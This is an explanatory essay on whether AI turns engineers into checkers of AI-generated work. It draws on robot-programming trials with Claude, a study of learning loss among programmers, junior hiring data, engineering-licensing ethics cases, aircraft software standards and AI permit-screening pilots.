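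The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the four programming tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without it read wrong claims online and gave up on the easiest method. It needed a hint from the organisers, so the real gap was probably larger. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball on its own.

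The team with Claude also made beginners' mistakes. It told the robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. It also trained its program to look for a green ball, which the robot had trouble finding on green artificial grass. People could see that something had gone wrong without knowing much about robotics. A fault that appeared only after a month of use would have been a harder test of whether beginners can check such work.

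With only two teams, one capable person could account for much of the difference. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it may have been unusually slow.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch: Phase two*, repeated the programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team. The model finished the same four tasks in an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds. One researcher supervised, plugging in the laptop, entering the first prompt and approving the model's commands. Less than a year earlier, eight AI researchers had found these tasks difficult.

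The model still couldn't make the robot fetch the ball by itself. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it toward the starting point, but couldn't control the push. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers did program the robot to fetch the ball. Ilie and colleagues think the model could too, with more time and better supporting software. The two rounds are decent evidence that people now need less skill to make a first attempt, at least when anyone can see whether the result works.

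### Learning with the answer available

Shen and Tamkin's own experiment tested whether people learn less about a task when AI helps them do it. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, and all had to write two short programs with it. A randomly chosen half could ask a chatbot that was able to write complete, correct solutions to both tasks. After up to 35 minutes, everyone took a quiz without AI.

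People who had used AI scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin put at 17%, or two grades. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which required people to find and explain errors in code, though this comparison was exploratory. On average, the AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes asking the chatbot questions. Those without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned more.

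How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
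| Let AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to check or fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, while the 12 in the last three averaged 33%. But people chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with, so the table can't show that telling a junior engineer to ask better questions would close the gap.

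The quiz measured knowledge that a checker would need, but it didn't ask anyone to review AI's work. Participants took it immediately after a single session with an older model, GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more because people can use them with less thought. That's plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Do experienced people catch more faults?

Experienced engineers probably catch more of AI's mistakes than beginners do, but there is little direct evidence of how many more. The chip-company engineers told Moss and colleagues that novices might miss such errors, but this was an informed opinion rather than a measurement. A proper test would be to give beginners and experts the same AI designs, with known faults, and count how many each group missed.

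The difference between expert and beginner checkers matters more when more of AI's attempts are faulty. Suppose an expert misses 5% of faulty designs, as in the earlier arithmetic, and a beginner misses 20%. If 80% of attempts are sound, about 1.2% of the designs the expert accepts are faulty, compared with 4.8% for the beginner. If only half are sound, the expert's figure rises to 4.8%, the same as the beginner's before, and the beginner's rises to 16.7%.

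People in the chip industry disagree about what experience a checker needs. In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI’s Impact On Engineering Jobs May Be Different Than Expected*, Kexun Zhang of ChipAgents distinguishes familiarity with low-level tools from a wider understanding of how projects succeed and fail. He thinks the first becomes less important with each generation of tools. Andy Nightingale of Arteris suggests that a mathematician who knows what results to expect could check a circuit without knowing how to program it.

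People who can't read RTL can still catch some problems in a chip design. A fire-safety specialist could tell from a smoke-alarm chip's behaviour that the horn sounds too late, but she would be unlikely to notice that a signal between two clocks occasionally arrives at a bad moment. Design Conductor's developers wanted experienced architects for a similar reason, because they could see when the agent was trying to fix the wrong thing.

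### The paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about scientists at a large American company who used AI to search for new materials. It reported that the scientists spent less of their time generating ideas and more of it judging the AI's suggestions. For about six months, the paper looked like excellent evidence that AI turns designers into checkers.

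According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper covered more than 1,000 researchers. Teams with AI supposedly produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and made 17% more product innovations. *Nature* wrote about it, and Toner-Rodgers submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal.

Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom the paper's author thanked in a footnote, came to doubt the research and took their concerns to the university, which carried out a confidential review. In May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that the author was no longer at MIT. Privacy rules prevented MIT from releasing details of the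 review, so the public doesn't know exactly what was wrong.

The paper can't support any claim, and it isn't evidence for or against the shift from generating to judging. Acemoglu and Autor said they spoke out because people were still using its findings in discussions of AI and science, so an article that describes the same shift may be repeating the paper without naming it.

### Where future checkers will come from

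Catalini and colleagues argue that automating junior work will eventually leave firms without enough people who can check the work, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, people build expertise by doing routine work. If AI does that work, fewer people gain expertise just when firms need more of it. Senior people make the problem worse when they record what they know, because firms can use those records to train AI that replaces them.

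The effect would be slow. Suppose a firm has 100 senior engineers, each of whom stays for 20 years, so five leave every year. It hires ten juniors a year, and half of them become seniors after five years. If it starts hiring eight juniors a year instead, the number of seniors doesn't change for five years, then falls by one a year. Ten years after the cut, the firm still has 95. Even if it had stopped hiring juniors altogether, it would have 75. Each firm can also hope to recruit seniors trained elsewhere, but that doesn't work if every firm does it.

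A shortage of checkers would therefore still be hard to detect, but a fall in junior hiring should already be visible. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for one in payroll records covering millions of American workers. By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The paper found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy, but the gap for young workers had grown steadily since it was first reported in August 2025.

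This is the pattern the argument predicts, but it could have other causes. When a company freezes hiring or doesn't replace people who leave, young people lose out first, whatever the reason. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that seniority rules can have a similar effect by concentrating departures among recent recruits, and that an age gap alone doesn't identify the cause.

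*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes two studies with different findings. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment in firms that adopted AI, mostly because those firms hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. Iscenko and Millet found that in occupations highly exposed to AI, advertisements for junior and senior jobs had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. The decline began months before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't have started it. According to *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026), managers expect AI to reduce their hiring of both junior and experienced staff over the next two years.

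The fall has been especially sharp in South Korea. Large technology companies there used to recruit new software engineers in annual groups, but the leading ones have stopped. *Who Will Become the Next Senior* (2026) reports that advertisements for IT jobs fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and that only 4.4% were for entry-level positions. It also says that it is hard to establish how much of the decline AI caused.

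AI is probably reducing the number of young people who enter these occupations, but its share of the decline is uncertain. The figures cover whole occupations, many of them outside engineering. They also can't show whether the juniors who are hired are learning less, which would leave fewer people able to check work even if hiring recovered.

### Can practice replace junior work?

Catalini and colleagues expect AI to generate practice that helps people discover their talents and master a field sooner, which might solve the problem they describe. An engineer working on real products may see only a few serious failures a year and wait months to learn what caused them. A simulator could give her 20 faulty designs in a week and immediately show her what she missed. The circuit board with planted faults that Diode's AI reviewer examined would be a good exercise of this kind.

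Their answer is a prediction, and practice with planted faults is limited because people can plant only the kinds of fault they already know about. An exercise based on the UL 217 tests would teach people to recognise an alarm that reacts to broiled hamburgers, but not one that reacts to bacon. Shen and Tamkin's results also suggest that trainees need to struggle with some errors themselves, which may be hard to arrange. In an early pilot of their experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

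Chip-software companies are more optimistic. Sathishkumar Balasubramanian of Siemens EDA told Semiconductor Engineering that recruits will learn from AI as if from a professor, so he won't have to "waste experienced engineers" on training them. Daniel Rose of ChipAgents says AI lets new graduates have an effect on the industry that would otherwise take them ten years to achieve. Both work for companies that sell such AI tools, and neither gave evidence that people trained this way are good at finding faults.

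Junior engineers could also start by checking. Chip companies have employed many verification engineers since well before generative AI, so an engineering career doesn't have to begin with design. But a beginner who checks AI's work still needs someone to point out what she missed. If the company has cut its senior staff too, as the managers' expectations suggest it might, it may have nobody with time to do that.

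### What an engineer's seal requires

For some designs, a company can't choose who checks the work on skill alone. In the United States, plans for structures such as bridges usually need the seal of a licensed engineer, who may apply it only if she was in *responsible charge* of the work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, says the engineer must be active from conception to completion. She has to make the engineering decisions herself or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing drawings after somebody else has finished them doesn't meet that requirement.

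Under this definition, a licensed engineer can't become only a checker. If an AI tool produces the plans for a footbridge and she first sees them when they are complete, even a perfect review wouldn't entitle her to seal them. She has to take part earlier, for example by deciding which loads the bridge must carry and which kinds of structure to consider. The rule therefore requires engineers to spend some time on design and specification as well as verification.

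The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, which licenses the state's engineers, applies the principle to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under the guidelines, an engineer who uses AI must verify the data she gives it, keep records of its inputs and outputs, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". She also shouldn't use AI for a kind of project she isn't already competent to do.

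Under these guidelines, the person who seals a design must have the skill to produce it. They don't have to reproduce every result, which would undo most of the time savings. A beginner can use AI to draft a footbridge but can't take responsibility for it. The guidelines also make junior training more important, because future engineers have to learn somewhere to do the work without AI.

### Two AI drafts by one engineer

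NSPE's ethics board considered a more detailed case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, has to write a report on groundwater contamination at a site and to design changes to the infrastructure there. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts has retired, so Engineer A uses AI for both tasks.

Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, and the client is mostly satisfied with it. But Engineer A gives the design plans only a cursory review before sealing them. The client then finds that dimensions don't line up and that the plans omit safety features local regulations require.

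The board found no fault with using AI itself. It accepted that Engineer A had kept control of the report, but said Engineer A should have cited technical sources and asked permission before entering the client's information into the tool. It found that sealing the plans was unethical because Engineer A had not been in responsible charge of them. The board wrote that AI-generated work needs "at least the same level of scrutiny as human-created work".

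This is a little hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition, since Engineer A also reviewed the report after AI had drafted it. The board's comparison of AI to an intern helps explain the difference. An engineer can direct either one by setting guidelines and constraints, then challenge the recommendations and accept a result only after understanding it. Directing the work in this way counts as taking part in it, so AI can still do most of the drafting.

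In an earlier case, 98-3, the board considered an engineer who bought a CD-ROM advertised to engineers as able to design and cost any construction project. The advertisement read, "never designed a highway before? No problem." The engineer then started offering to design facilities, despite having no experience of such work. The board said this was unethical because technology can't replace engineering judgement.

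These duties don't apply to every engineer. NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions* objects that state laws exempt some engineers and organisations from licensing. The engineers who design the smoke alarm may never have to seal anything. In Europe the rules vary by country, but Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) says that engineers with the authority to sign off work have a personal responsibility they can't delegate to a tool.

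### A second person for aircraft software

Aircraft certification relies less on one engineer's signature than on separating the people who do the work from those who check it. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, sorts software by how serious a failure would be. If a failure could cause a crash, people who did not do the work must carry out many of the checks. A separate checker can catch misreadings like the one about the hush button.

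The standard also lets software tools do some of this independent checking. If a tool replaces a check and nobody reviews its output, the company must first show that the tool is reliable enough for that job. This would be hard to show for a language model that can give different answers to the same question. Even two different people may not provide an independent check if both rely on the same AI model.

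### What remains for people at the permit office

Local governments also check designs before they allow construction. Since 1 September 2026, people in Honolulu who want to build or alter a house have had to put their plans through an AI tool called CivCheck before they apply for a permit. The tool points out likely problems so that applicants can correct them. The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1* says the AI check neither replaces the official plan review, which city staff still do, nor guarantees a permit.

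*DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck*, from the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting, reports early results in which applications that had gone through CivCheck needed an average of 7.7 corrections, compared with 23.5 for others. Reviews took 32.5 days instead of 73. But the comparison covers only 19 projects with the tool and 17 without, and using it was voluntary at the time, so the applicants who did may have been more careful than average. The department also measured review time in days, not staff hours. Some of the checking has moved to applicants, much as software reviewers want authors to check their own code first.

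Seattle's test of the same tool shows why the staff review is still necessary. CivCheck uses AI to read the plans, then applies fixed rules to what it finds. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes a trial on 29 past applications, for which staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejection at the first stage, when they check that an application is complete. The tool found 48 of the 90, just over half. The city reports 87% because it leaves out 35 reasons that were outside the 34 checks it had set up.

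It also called for a land survey in four cases where staff had decided none was necessary. In one case, the house stood on a steep slope, which normally requires a survey, but the owner wanted to work only inside an existing basement. Staff consulted the geotechnical team and waived the requirement. Under a fixed rule about slopes, the owner would have paid for an unnecessary survey.

In a second trial, the tool checked whether 57 applications complied with building and land-use rules. Its results matched the reviewers' final decisions about 92% of the time. In 6.4% of checks, it passed something that a reviewer wanted corrected. If that rate applies to all 1,262 checks, the tool missed between one and two corrections per application on average, even though the trial covered only some of the rules. In one of its measures, the city also counted a lack of feedback as agreement, and reviewers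 gave no feedback on 1,176 of the checks. Some reviewers may have agreed with the tool, but others may not have looked closely.

CivCheck may also change who can review plans. Kumar, a representative of its maker, told Route Fifty that the software lets entry-level reviewers work to the same standard as the most experienced ones (*How tech sped up Honolulu’s housing permits*, 2025). The director of Honolulu's department told StateScoop that it helps train new staff by highlighting the parts of a plan they should examine. That sounds useful for common faults, but the basement case needed somebody who understood what the survey was for. Neither city has published a test of whether new reviewers who learn with the tool acquire that kind of judgement.

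### Real checking or only a signature?

Legal responsibility gives a checker good reasons to be careful. In the earlier example, a firm that expected to pay for only 30% of the damage saved money by skipping a check. An engineer who could lose her licence risks more than her share of the damages. She can also refuse to seal a design, which gives her some power over a manager who wants it finished.

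But a seal doesn't show how much time the engineer spent on the plans. In the groundwater case, the client noticed that safety features were missing, and a less attentive client might have built from the plans. NSPE calls sealing work without properly taking part in it "plan-stamping" and considers it unethical.

AI could make plan-stamping more tempting. Suppose an engineer seals one design a week and spends all 40 hours on it. If AI lets her office produce five designs a week and she seals them all, she has eight hours for each. That might be enough if the designs are simple and software has already checked the calculations. North Carolina's guidelines don't set minimum hours or a maximum number of seals, and a fixed number would make little sense for designs that range from a fence to a bridge.

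The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors wants engineers to keep records, and these offer a better way to tell whether an engineer really checked a design. A board that doubted a design could ask the engineer to explain why she chose a particular load, or to reproduce a calculation without AI. She would struggle to do either if she had only glanced at the drawings. But the board would need a reason to ask, and it might not have one until after a failure.

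Offices could also test their checking before anything fails. Seattle measured its tool by running it on applications whose faults staff had already recorded. An engineering firm could test its reviewers in a similar way by adding a few plans with known faults to the normal queue, counting how many of the faults they caught, and removing the plans before construction. If a reviewer who used to catch nine faults in ten caught only six in ten after the number of designs doubled, the firm would know that its signatures had become weaker evidence that a design was sound.
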